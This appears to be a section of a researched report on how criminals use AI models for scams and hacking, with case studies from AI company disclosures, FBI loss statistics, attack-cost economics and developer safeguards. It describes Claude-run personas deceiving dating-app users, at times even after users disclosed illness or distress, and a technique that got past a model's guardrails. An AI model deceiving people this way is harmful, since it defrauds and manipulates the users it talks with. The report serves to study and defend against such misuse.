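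A model cannot speed up deception in the same way, because it must wait for someone to open the email or answer the phone. But it can contact many people while it waits and continue the attack as soon as one responds. Quick reporting is therefore more valuable, because a company may now have only a few hours between an employee's mistake and the theft of its data.

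## What have AI companies found scammers doing with their models?

Most fraud against individuals requires no break-in, because the scammer only needs to keep a stranger talking and then get them to pay. If the scammer uses an AI model to help with the conversation, the company that provides the model can see part of how the scam works. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such cases. The case with the most detailed figures involves a network of dating apps where most of the users were fictitious.

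### Two messages a second

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people on them. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and aimed them at users in the United States. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked with at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages.

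That is about 169,000 messages a day, or two every second. Each persona sent about 500 messages in the two weeks (36 a day), and each user received about 94 (just under seven a day). The true averages may be lower, because Anthropic gives the numbers of personas and users as minimums. People also use dating apps unevenly, so many users' totals would differ from the average. For example, if half the users left after five messages, the other half received about 184 each.

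If one person can send a message a minute for ten hours a day, it would take about 280 people to match Claude's output. That is close to the number who did the contacting and chatting in a 300-person scam division in Myanmar, which insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and once they ran out they had to buy more with coins sold in the app. A persona therefore only had to keep the user writing, and never had to invent a medical emergency or recommend an investment.

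Dating sites charged by the message before language models existed. Women who used one called AmoLatina told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) that they had paid for every text, emoji and video message, while the attractive profiles writing to them used the site for free and kept them paying. If the women are right, the dating-app studio mainly found a way to run an existing kind of business with far fewer staff.

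### Why the studio still hired people

About a quarter of the profiles that users saw belonged to real people. The studio recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. These gig workers could appear on live video calls and follow users back from real accounts, which Claude could not do. A user who had doubts and then saw a real face on a call would probably trust the whole app more, including the profiles with no real person behind them. When no worker was free, the software could play a pre-recorded video instead. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

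Anthropic does not say how many people the studio hired. Users saw three personas for every real person as they swiped. That ratio would imply about 1,600 workers only if the apps showed every profile equally often.

The workers also used AI. A small model from another company suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. This stopped Claude from sending its own reply, which implies that Claude could also answer for the workers, so someone matched with a real person could still have been talking to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say what the workers knew, and some may have thought they were being paid to liven up an ordinary dating app.

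The small model also rated faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings, and a third model produced the personas' pictures. Anthropic thinks the work was split this way deliberately. The aim may also have been to save money, since honest developers use cheap models for simple jobs too. Splitting the work meant that each AI company could see only its own share. The supplier of the image model, for example, would have seen the portraits but not the conversations.

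Earlier operations had also spread their work in this way. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's regular report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* noted that the company was increasingly banning people who appeared to use several models. Anthropic shared its findings about the dating apps with the other suppliers.

### What a single conversation showed

Anthropic had access to the conversations, but found that no single exchange revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, whose users know they are talking to a program. The dating apps were fraudulent because the studio advertised real people and charged users to talk to them, but the text sent to Claude didn't mention the advertising or the charges. Claude answered in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

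That account understates the warning signs a little, though they were probably not enough to prove fraud. The studio had told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The maker of an honest companion app may want its characters to stay in role, but has much less reason to put off users who think somebody could appear on camera. In a small number of the sampled cases, Claude also identified the harm in its written reasoning. In some of these, Claude stayed in character even though users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

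The pattern across accounts was much more revealing. Thousands of personas ran on accounts that the studio obtained and rotated through resellers. OpenAI has had the same difficulty with requests to translate a text or build a website, which may be innocent or criminal depending on the context, so it looks for patterns in what an account does over time.

### Contact, emotion, payment

OpenAI divides scams into three steps: the ping, when the scammer contacts strangers; the zing, when the scammer stirs up a strong emotion such as affection, greed or fear; and the sting, when the scammer extracts money. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* introduced these terms in its account of a fake employer that probably operated from Cambodia. The scam offered people more than $5 for liking a TikTok post, at a time when some online sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand likes.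 It then excited recruits by showing them their supposed earnings, and finally asked them for a deposit to unlock larger rewards.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a partly automated romance scam that targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely came from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an invented dating agency and paid to place them on social media. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

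On Telegram, staff who used ChatGPT shared the work with automated software. Once the man seemed to trust the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentor, a person using ChatGPT to write and translate, pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. Finally, the staff invented more fees to get one large payment, then blocked him.

The operation was organised like a sales company, with departments for finding leads, receiving them and supervising staff. ChatGPT wrote daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned and the amount the scammers hoped to take in the last step. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI mistakenly converts to $12,000. At about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, the sum is roughly $1,200.

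OpenAI thinks targeted advertising did much to draw the men in. It also found that results varied widely among operations that used AI-written content, so the writing was probably not the main reason they succeeded or failed.

The same report covers a second scam, also very likely from Cambodia, that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators posed as at least six law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and charged upfront fees to recover the losses. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. The FBI has issued a public warning about this scam, so in this case there is outside evidence that the fraud was real.

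In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a network probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Its members ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some practiced romance baiting, using dating personas to win people's trust and then offering them fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling sites with bonuses to pay out, or as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages and to produce images of forged documents, such as passports and legal notices.

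A safeguard that looks for one type of scam would miss much of what such a network does. The three steps are a better guide because the romance, gambling and police scams all follow them. The dating apps fit the steps less well, because users began paying soon after they began talking and never received a large final demand that might have alerted them or their bank.

### The people at the keyboard

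Some of the people who typed these messages may have been victims too. In the July case, OpenAI found advertisements seeking "chatters" to work in Poipet, with travel, food, housing and immigration papers provided. It also found records of workers' debts, loan repayments, disciplinary fines and pay deductions. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, attempts to escape, and the possibility that trafficking victims forced to work in scams could be prosecuted.

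OpenAI could not determine the circumstances of any particular worker, but the signs fit what trafficking survivors who had worked in such compounds told Gressel and colleagues. They also fit an earlier case in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), in which a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its staff asked about the criminal penalties for online fraud.

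Some of the people involved may not have been captives. In the Indonesian romance case, a user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. A willing employee and a prisoner may send exactly the same messages, so a company that bans an account learns little about which of the two was using it. A compound's office work, such as lists of fines and debts, gives investigators evidence of how it treats its workers that messages to victims would not.

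### Hired under a false name

Another kind of fraud deceives employers, although they do get real work for their money. North Korean workers take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under invented identities and send their wages home. Anthropic's August 2025 report cites FBI assessments that such schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes.

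Anthropic found these workers using Claude at every stage. It helped them invent a career history, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and answer questions during coding tests. Most use came after they were hired, with Anthropic judging about 80% of the activity to be consistent with holding a job. By task, 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers.

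Anthropic concludes in its report that the North Korean workers appear unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude, partly because they asked such basic questions about programming and everyday English. But Anthropic sees only what people ask, and people ask about the things they can't do. Competent programmers also ask chatbots many simple questions, and nobody tested what these workers could do unaided. The figures support the narrower conclusion that workers used the model to keep deceiving their colleagues day after day. If Anthropic is right about their skills, North Korea no longer has to train each worker for years and can place many more of them.

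OpenAI reported similar schemes in June 2025, though it could not establish the nationality of those involved. A core group tried to automate résumé writing and looked for people in the United States to receive company laptops. A second group, probably contractors, filled in applications and asked the core group about their own pay. Some of the people posing as applicants may have been in Africa. OpenAI could not tell how many applications led to jobs.

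### From translation to conversation

OpenAI found in October 2025 that the scammers it had caught used ChatGPT mostly for simple tasks such as translation. In the fake-employer scam, the scammers typically had it translate an incoming message into Chinese and then translate their reply back.

Other groups had models do more of the writing. One Cambodian operation had ChatGPT write biographies for invented investment experts, then pasted in messages that seemed to come from targets and asked it to reply as the expert. Another operation invited strangers to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen supposed investors discussed their trades. The scammers wrote all the investors' messages and had ChatGPT translate the whole conversation at once.

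A third kind of operation sold the writing as a service. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers. It offered replies from several companies' models and advertised Claude as the emotionally intelligent one, but users still had to hold the conversations themselves. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of them used Claude or defrauded anyone.

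| Case | What the models did | What people did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake employer (June 2025) | Mostly translated | Conducted the conversations | Unknown |
| Romance-message bot (August 2025) | Wrote replies on request | Conversed with targets | Over 10,000 customers a month |
| Mixed scams, Poipet (July 2026) | Translated, wrote messages, made images | Ran the personas | Perhaps hundreds of targets |
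| Indonesian romance scam (February 2026) | Received targets, shared the chat | Pressed for payment | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time |
| Dating apps (April 2026) | Held conversations on their own | Made video calls, sent some messages | At least 25,000 users |

The table lists the cases from least to most automated, not by date. The Poipet network, exposed in July 2026, relied more on people than the Indonesian scam exposed in February did. Evidently, not all criminals have switched to having models hold conversations on their own, even though models have been able to do so for some time.

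The way victims pay may explain part of the difference. The dating apps charged users automatically, so nobody had to talk them into a transfer. In the Indonesian scam, the chatbot made first contact with the men, and people took over to ask for money. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied had a similar handover. Two recent cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that scammers trust models with friendly conversation sooner than with asking for money.

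In Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment, 22 volunteers trusted a model more than a human partner. The dating-app studio held conversations with over a thousand times as many people, who had not agreed to keep talking. This shows that models can keep up such conversations with large numbers of people. But there was no comparison group and nobody measured the users' trust, so it remains unclear whether models do this better than people.

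### Three checks for every scam

OpenAI also reports that people paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT millions of times a month to ask whether they are genuine. In an October 2025 report, it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. For every scam operation in the report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for somebody.

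The estimate is less comforting than it sounds. If *I* is the number of times a month that people use ChatGPT to identify scams and *S* is the number of times that scammers use it, "up to three times" means

*I* / *S* ≤ 3, so *S* ≥ *I* / 3.

"Millions" means at least two million, so if both statements cover the same period and count the same thing, scammers used ChatGPT at least 670,000 times a month.

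OpenAI does not explain whether a "use" is a message, a conversation or a person, and the ratio might be quite different in each case. A scammer's use can also affect far more people, since checking a message protects one person at most, while a scammer can have one message translated and send it to ten thousand phones. A check helps only if the person is suspicious enough to ask and the answer is correct, comes before the payment and persuades them. Users of a convincing dating app may never become suspicious.

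Detection also skews the ratio, because a person checking whether a message is a scam says so, while a scammer who wants a paragraph translated doesn't mention the scam. OpenAI has therefore probably missed a larger share of the scammers than of the people checking, which would make the true ratio lower. The estimate also covers only ChatGPT, so it leaves out criminals who have moved to another model, even if their targets still bring the messages to ChatGPT.

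### What the companies cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot observe a scammer who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Such models can easily translate and hold friendly chats, so the simplest and most common uses in these reports are also the easiest to hide from the companies. Bans may lead scammers to switch to these models sooner. A studio that already divides its work among several models could use an open-weight model for its conversations instead.

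The companies also miss an unknown number of accounts on their own services. Outsiders helped to uncover three of the cases in this section. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead to the Poipet network, an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot, and public reporting exposed many of the North Korean workers' accounts. This suggests that the companies' own monitoring overlooks sizeable operations. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, but that count is a poor guide to how many there were.

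People who watch scams from the outside have a different blind spot, because they can't tell when AI has translated or polished a message. This could explain why Graphika, a company that investigates deceptive online networks, found little use of generative AI in romance scams in its public 2025 report, while all 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, starting in late 2024, used ChatGPT every day. Graphika has seen more use since its report, but part of the increase may be a shift to uses that outsiders can detect, such as AI-generated photographs.

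The largest gap in the evidence is how much money the scammers stole. OpenAI states that the full losses in the Poipet case are unknown. Users there mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. For the Indonesian scam, OpenAI relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day. Staff may exaggerate such figures to please a supervisor, and the sums in the daily reports were partly targets that the scammers hoped to reach. OpenAI is also inconsistent about the number of victims. It first says the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but later says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time, some of whom might not have paid anything.

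Anthropic did not say how much money users of the dating apps lost. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that the company also did not name the studio or say whether any user had gone to the police, and that no third party had verified the findings. The 25,000 people had all talked with a persona, but some may never have bought a coin. The studio would have taken $50,000 if a tenth of them spent $20 each, or $1.25 million if half spent $100 each. The app stores and payment companies that handled the purchases could work out which estimate is closer, but they have not published a figure.

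## How much is lost, and does AI make such crime cheaper?

AI companies can read a scammer's messages but rarely learn how much money changed hands. Victims can tell the police what they lost, but often not how the scammer worked.

### The FBI's figure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from people and businesses. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

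Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. AI's share is much smaller in most other frauds that depend on persuasion. (In business email compromise, the fraudster takes over or imitates a company's email to redirect payments.)

| Type of fraud | All losses | AI-related losses | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
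| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

The breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and about $799 million of the losses. The FBI doesn't explain the gap. Its tables for all crime also add up to less than the totals, so some complaints probably have no listed type.

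The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. The difference is mostly because so many AI-related complaints concerned investment fraud, where losses are large. In romance and technical support fraud, the AI-related complaints had smaller average losses than the rest, so the figures don't show that AI makes a given scam more lucrative.

### What counts as AI-related

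A complaint gets the label if the reported information refers to artificial intelligence. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI.

It can therefore include crimes in which AI played no part. Someone who put their savings into a fake "AI trading robot" would naturally mention AI, even if people wrote every message. This may be one reason investment fraud has such a high share. In the copyright and counterfeiting category, only 63 AI-related complaints account for 38% of all reported losses, and some of those complainants may have been objecting to an AI product that copied their work.

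The label also misses cases, probably many more of them. A victim reading a scam message can't tell that a model translated it. The FBI infers that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, because AI-related investment losses are so much smaller than investment losses overall. That gap isn't enough evidence by itself, since it could also exist because most investment scammers never used AI. Insiders from scam compounds gave Gressel and colleagues better evidence when they described daily use of ChatGPT. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to similar operations. If most of them work as the insiders described, AI played some part in several billion dollars of losses.

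But "some part" could mean translating a message that a bilingual worker would otherwise have translated. Even if losses from crimes that involved AI are far above $893 million, the losses that would not have happened without AI could be well below it, and no official figure measures either amount.

### Crimes that nobody reports

The FBI can count only the losses that people report. In 2025 it received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, with total losses of $32 million. The FBI calls this total artificially low because some victims report no amount and it excludes lost business. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an article from a Washington think tank, mentions one law firm that paid $19 million in 2026, more than half of the FBI's total for 2025.

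Estimates that include unreported fraud are much higher and vary widely. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares that $150 billion with the FBI's $20.9 billion, which is about a seventh as much. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates of $500 billion or more a year. Multiplying either estimate by 4.3% would not give a usable figure for AI, because nobody knows whether unreported crimes involve AI as often as reported ones.

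The FBI also didn't record its AI label in 2023 or 2024, so these data can't show whether AI-related losses are rising. Total losses are rising, but they were already rising fast before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. In dollars, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest. These totals can't show whether AI contributed to the growth.

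### The break-even rate

Hazell's condition for a profitable attack, *p* × *V* > *c*, also gives the break-even rate, which is the share of targets who must pay for the attempts to cover their cost:

*p*₀ = *c* / *V*,

where *c* is the cost per target and *V* is the average taking per success.

In a hypothetical example, a scammer spends $2 in wages on each person contacted and takes $1,000 on average from each one who pays. The scammer breaks even if one person in 500 (0.2%) pays. If only one in 1,000 pays, contacting 1,000 people costs $2,000 and brings in $1,000, so the scammer gives up.

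Now suppose a model does the same work for 10 cents a person and is just as persuasive as the worker. Contacting 1,000 people costs $100 and still brings in $1,000, so a scam that lost money now makes $900. Doubling the persuasiveness at the old cost would only have let the scammer break even.

The result depends on wages being the whole cost. If $1 of the $2 went on phone numbers, accounts and advertising, which a model doesn't make cheaper, the cost per person would fall only to $1.10, and the scam would still lose money.

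Collecting the money costs something too. If each success requires a further expense *k*, for example to pay the people who launder the money, the formula becomes

*p*₀ = *c* / (*V* − *k*).

When *k* is as large as *V*, no response rate is high enough, however cheap the messages are.

### What the published estimates assume

In 2023, Heiding and colleagues argued that models save attackers time and so lower the revenue a phishing campaign needs. After the 2024 experiment, they reported that researching a target and writing an individual message by hand had taken them about 34 minutes. Full automation cost about 4 cents per email for the model, plus a cent for the web domain it was sent from.

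They assumed that each successful attack brings in $136, a figure from the security industry. They found no credible estimate of how often a click earns the attacker money, so they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, which are 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%, depending on the industry.

The table below applies the break-even formula to their figures, using the middle rate and the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that they assumed for a phisher abroad.

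| Method | Cost per email | Break-even rate | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworked spam | $1.38 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Human experts | $2.75 | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Model, checked by a person | $0.45 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Full automation | $0.14 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The last three methods succeed equally often, so automation's only advantage is its lower cost. Heiding and colleagues calculate that, under these assumptions, a phisher who fully automates the work earns about $95 an hour more than in an ordinary job, while one who writes like the experts earns $2 an hour less.

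The figures for human work overstate the labour required. They include 15 minutes for every copy of the spam and 30 minutes for every copy of the experts' email, although the experts wrote a single message for their whole group. If either message were sent to a thousand people, it would take only a couple of seconds of labour per copy. Heiding and colleagues warn, however, that the experts' message would probably work less well on a larger and more varied audience.

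The figures for automation look too optimistic because they are based on the 54% click rate from 26 volunteers. At the 10.4% rate that Czybik and colleagues found among university staff, the $95 falls to about $11, and a phisher who could earn an American wage would do better in a regular job. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, an omission that Heiding and colleagues acknowledge probably inflates all their profit figures. If each success took one extra hour of work, the $95 would fall to about $51, and if it took ten hours, to about $6.

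They also estimated that building the system would take 260 hours of work, or $16,120. To recover that cost, an attacker would have to target about 10,000 people at the middle conversion rate, and between 2,859 and 54,123 at the other rates. Coding agents have probably cut the building cost a good deal since 2024, but the conversion rate is still uncertain.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, look at attacks on computers rather than phishing. Attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. Carlini and colleagues argue that models could remove this choice, because software can now adapt to each victim. In one test, the cheapest commercial models cost $60 to $100 to search half a million company emails for sensitive information. A conventional program cost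 $1.50, but it found about half as many passwords and made more mistakes.

In May 2025 they judged that the attacks they studied were likely too expensive to be profitable "for now". They expected this to change soon because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that the models' errors hardly matter to a criminal, because if they cause 10% of attempts to fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This holds when failures are independent and go unnoticed. But in phishing from a hijacked account, as they point out, a single suspicious recipient can warn the account's owner and end the whole attack.

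*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) gives an even lower price, about 70 cents in model fees for one automated run of an experimental ransomware system, and concludes that attacks on smaller victims, once not worth the trouble, could become profitable. Some attackers don't pay the fees at all. Anthropic describes a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on access keys stolen from the company's customers. Published prices for model use may therefore overstate what criminals spend on it, but these prices don't include the cost of negotiating with a victim or moving the ransom.

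### More targets, or the same bottlenecks?

All this may mean that many more people and firms are now worth attacking. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, argues that when agents do the work, it costs little to try less obvious companies. Hazell made the same argument about ordinary people. Recent cases support this. In one, a criminal whom Anthropic tracked used similar techniques against about thirty companies in four days.

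CSIS adds that small firms may suffer most. Large companies can pay bigger ransoms, but they can also afford better security, and AI developers have given them earlier access to the models best at finding flaws. This forecast depends partly on how developers share those models.

The other reading is that writing and talking were never the main constraint. Criminals still have to find the few people who will respond, get the money out of their accounts and turn it into a form they can spend. The criminal who attacked the thirty companies had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, but Anthropic does not report any payment.

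Scams that take large sums can still depend on people. In gold courier scams, a model can make the phone call, but someone has to collect the cash or precious metals from the victim in person. The FBI counted about 725 complaints of this kind, with losses of $312 million, or some $430,000 each. The total is more than a third of all AI-related losses.

Cryptocurrency weakens this argument. It lets victims send large sums abroad without a courier, and Carlini and colleagues cite it as a recent technology that changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 54% of all losses reported to the FBI and 74% of AI-related losses. Where payment is already easy, making conversation cheaper is more likely to increase the number of victims.

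If a gang is limited by how many victims it can collect money from, cheaper contact should add few victims but raise the average loss. Suppose a gang can launder money from 12 victims a month. It contacts 10,000 people, and 10 pay. A model then lets it contact 100,000 people, of whom 100 would pay, but it can still launder money from only 12. The number of victims rises by a fifth instead of tenfold, and the gang will choose the 12 richest, so the average loss goes up. If nothing limits collection, the gang takes money from all 100, including people it would once have ignored, and the average loss probably falls.

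The FBI's data are mixed on whether scammers are pursuing less lucrative victims. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. The fall could mean they are, but the FBI has also been running an operation against these scams, which may have stopped some victims before they lost everything. Among people over 60, complaints about all kinds of internet crime rose by 37% and losses by 59%, so their average loss rose by about 16%.

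The number of complaints is a poor measure of crime because a publicity campaign can raise it without any change in crime. Surveying a random sample of people every year about how much they had lost, and to what kind of fraud, would show whether the number of victims was growing faster than the amount taken. Insurers could provide similar data on firms by publishing claims by company size.

The price of laundering would be even more informative. If AI has made victims easier to find and laundering is the bottleneck, gangs will compete for launderers, who will charge a larger share of the money. If their share stays the same while the number of victims grows, the bottleneck is somewhere else or has gone. Police who raid scam compounds sometimes seize financial records, which could show what a gang paid for wages, AI and laundering in the same month. Investigators could also match the victims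 in those records with complaints to the FBI to find out how many of the people defrauded using AI had mentioned it.

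## What can AI developers do, and what must they do?

Police and banks usually learn of a fraud after somebody has paid. The model's developer can act earlier, because the scammer's requests pass through its servers. How much it can achieve depends mostly on how much those requests differ from honest ones.

### The purpose a model cannot see

Honest and dishonest requests to a chatbot can match word for word, and a fraudster has no reason to mention the fraud. A man who asks for help writing a friendly message to a woman he met online last week may be shy, or he may be writing to forty women under an invented name. A user who asks for a login page in a particular company's colours may be a web designer with a contract or someone who wants to steal passwords.

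The standard rule for weighing evidence shows why a better model doesn't solve this:

odds after reading the request = odds before × *r*,

where *r* is how many times likelier a fraudster is than an honest user to send that text. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for friendly messages comes from a fraudster (an invented figure). If both kinds of user write the same thing, *r* is 1, and the odds stay where they were. A developer that blocked all these requests would turn away 9,999 honest people for each fraudster.

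For some other requests *r* is very large. Hardly any honest user needs working ransomware, for example, so the text alone is strong evidence.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse prohibited requests by rewarding it for declining examples of them. The model then tends to decline similar requests. This method needs no extra computing once the model is in use.

There is little evidence that refusals do much against fraud. They hardly slowed Hazell down in 2023, and two years later Heiding and Lermen got five chatbots to write phishing messages aimed at their older volunteers. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that an operator can often leave out the part of a request that a model would refuse. Refusals may still discourage beginners, but we can't tell how many from reports on misuse, because a person who gives up leaves no case to report.

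Stricter refusals make models less useful to honest users. Bethany and colleagues needed GPT-4 to write phishing emails for a university's own security exercise. Novelists need to write convincing swindlers. People who ask ChatGPT whether a suspicious message is genuine submit the kind of text that a crude rule would reject.

### Filters on requests and answers

A misuse classifier can check the model's answers as well as the user's requests. Because the classifier is separate from the model, developers can improve it without retraining the model. Some developers also use probes, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity instead of its words. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now blocks some activity, including ransomware development and bulk data theft, in real time on its most capable models.

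The most impressive published figure is for Claude Fable 5, which has a classifier that blocks one technique for getting past its guardrails "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because hackers could misuse it. *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June the company released Fable 5, a version with guardrails that block some answers about cybersecurity and biology. Somebody then used the technique to get past the guardrails, which led the US government to impose export controls. The model returned on 1 July with the new classifier (Poireault, 2026).

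That is a good result against one technique that Anthropic already knew about, but it doesn't show how the classifier would do against a new one or how often it blocks legitimate requests. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.1% of legitimate ones. If a million requests include 100 harmful ones, the filter stops 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, or about ten legitimate requests for every harmful one. The ratio improves where legitimate requests are rare, as with ransomware, and gets worse where they are common, as with login pages.

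Anthropic's September 2026 report offers some evidence from actual use. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the malicious cyber operations in it used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. The filters may be the reason, but Fable was public for less than three months of that period, few people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

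Filters also use computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI announced the monitoring after an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An ordinary misuse filter would probably add less, because monitoring an agent's actions takes more work than screening a chat.

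### Anthropic holds back its new models

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

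In the same essay, Amodei also announced a delay in training a new model, which ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers. The pause on releases is a separate decision that concerns models that already exist, and its length depends on the filters.

A company rarely admits that its safeguards fall short, especially when acting on the problem loses it sales, so this admission is more informative than most favourable statistics. But in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't say what the standard is. Outsiders can't tell whether the filters missed too many attacks, blocked too many honest users or both, and they will have no number to check when Anthropic lifts the pause.

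The pause makes sense as a precaution against cyberattacks, since a more capable model could give attackers abilities they lack today. It probably does very little against fraud, because the dating-app studio needed a model that could flirt and remember a conversation, and many public models can already do that.

### Looking at the whole account

Reviewing an account means considering many weak clues together. A single friendly message is not evidence of fraud, but an account looks suspicious if it writes as several hundred people, always steers conversations away from video calls, and never stops for the night.

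Such clues can add up quickly. If each one is twice as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest user, and the clues are independent, ten of them multiply the odds of fraud by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the chance of fraud starts at one in 10,000, ten clues raise it to about 9%, and fifteen raise it to about 77%. Real clues overlap, so a developer would need more of them to reach the same probabilities.

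The published cases support the approach. For example, Anthropic recognised the dating-app network from the pattern across its accounts. Guru and colleagues also want to detect patterns of agent use that don't appear in any one request, such as a model carrying out many steps of an attack by itself and changing direction based on what it finds.

Account review is slow, because the clues accumulate while the fraud is going on. The criminal who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 reached at least 17 organisations in about a month. Account review also requires the developer to examine much more of what people write, including the messages of users who have done nothing wrong.

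Some of those users will look suspicious for innocent reasons. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that could spread by itself. They want their system to flag such a case for an investigator even though the user meant no harm. Flagging it is reasonable if a person then reviews the case, but less so if the account closes automatically.

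### What a ban costs a scammer

Banning an account stops whatever it was doing. It stops the scammer only if a new account is expensive or hard to get.

The break-even formula from Hazell's argument gives a way to estimate the effect. If a replacement account costs *A* and the scammer can use it on *n* people before the next ban, bans add *A* / *n* to the cost per target, and the break-even rate becomes

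*p*₀ = (*c* + *A* / *n*) / *V*.

Suppose again that a scammer spends 10 cents per target and gets $1,000 from each victim, and that a new account costs $20. Without bans, the scam breaks even with one victim per 10,000 targets. If each account lasts 1,000 targets, bans add 2 cents per target, and the scam needs one victim in about 8,300 to break even. If each account lasts only 20 targets, bans add $1 per target, and the scam needs one victim in about 900.

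The number of banned accounts, which companies often publish, is a poor measure of deterrence. Losing the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied could have been a serious obstacle for their owners or a minor inconvenience. It would be more useful to know how long the accounts lasted before they were banned and how many of their owners came back.

A wrongly banned user may lose saved work or a tool that their small business depends on. Faster bans rest on less evidence, so they will harm more honest users unless the developer also offers a quick appeal to a human.

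### Checking who the user is

Verified access means checking who is making a request instead of guessing at its purpose. In the formula, a verified identity changes the odds before anyone reads the request. This helps because security professionals often need what attackers need, such as a program that demonstrates a flaw. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program routes riskier requests of this kind through a process that lets defenders keep working.

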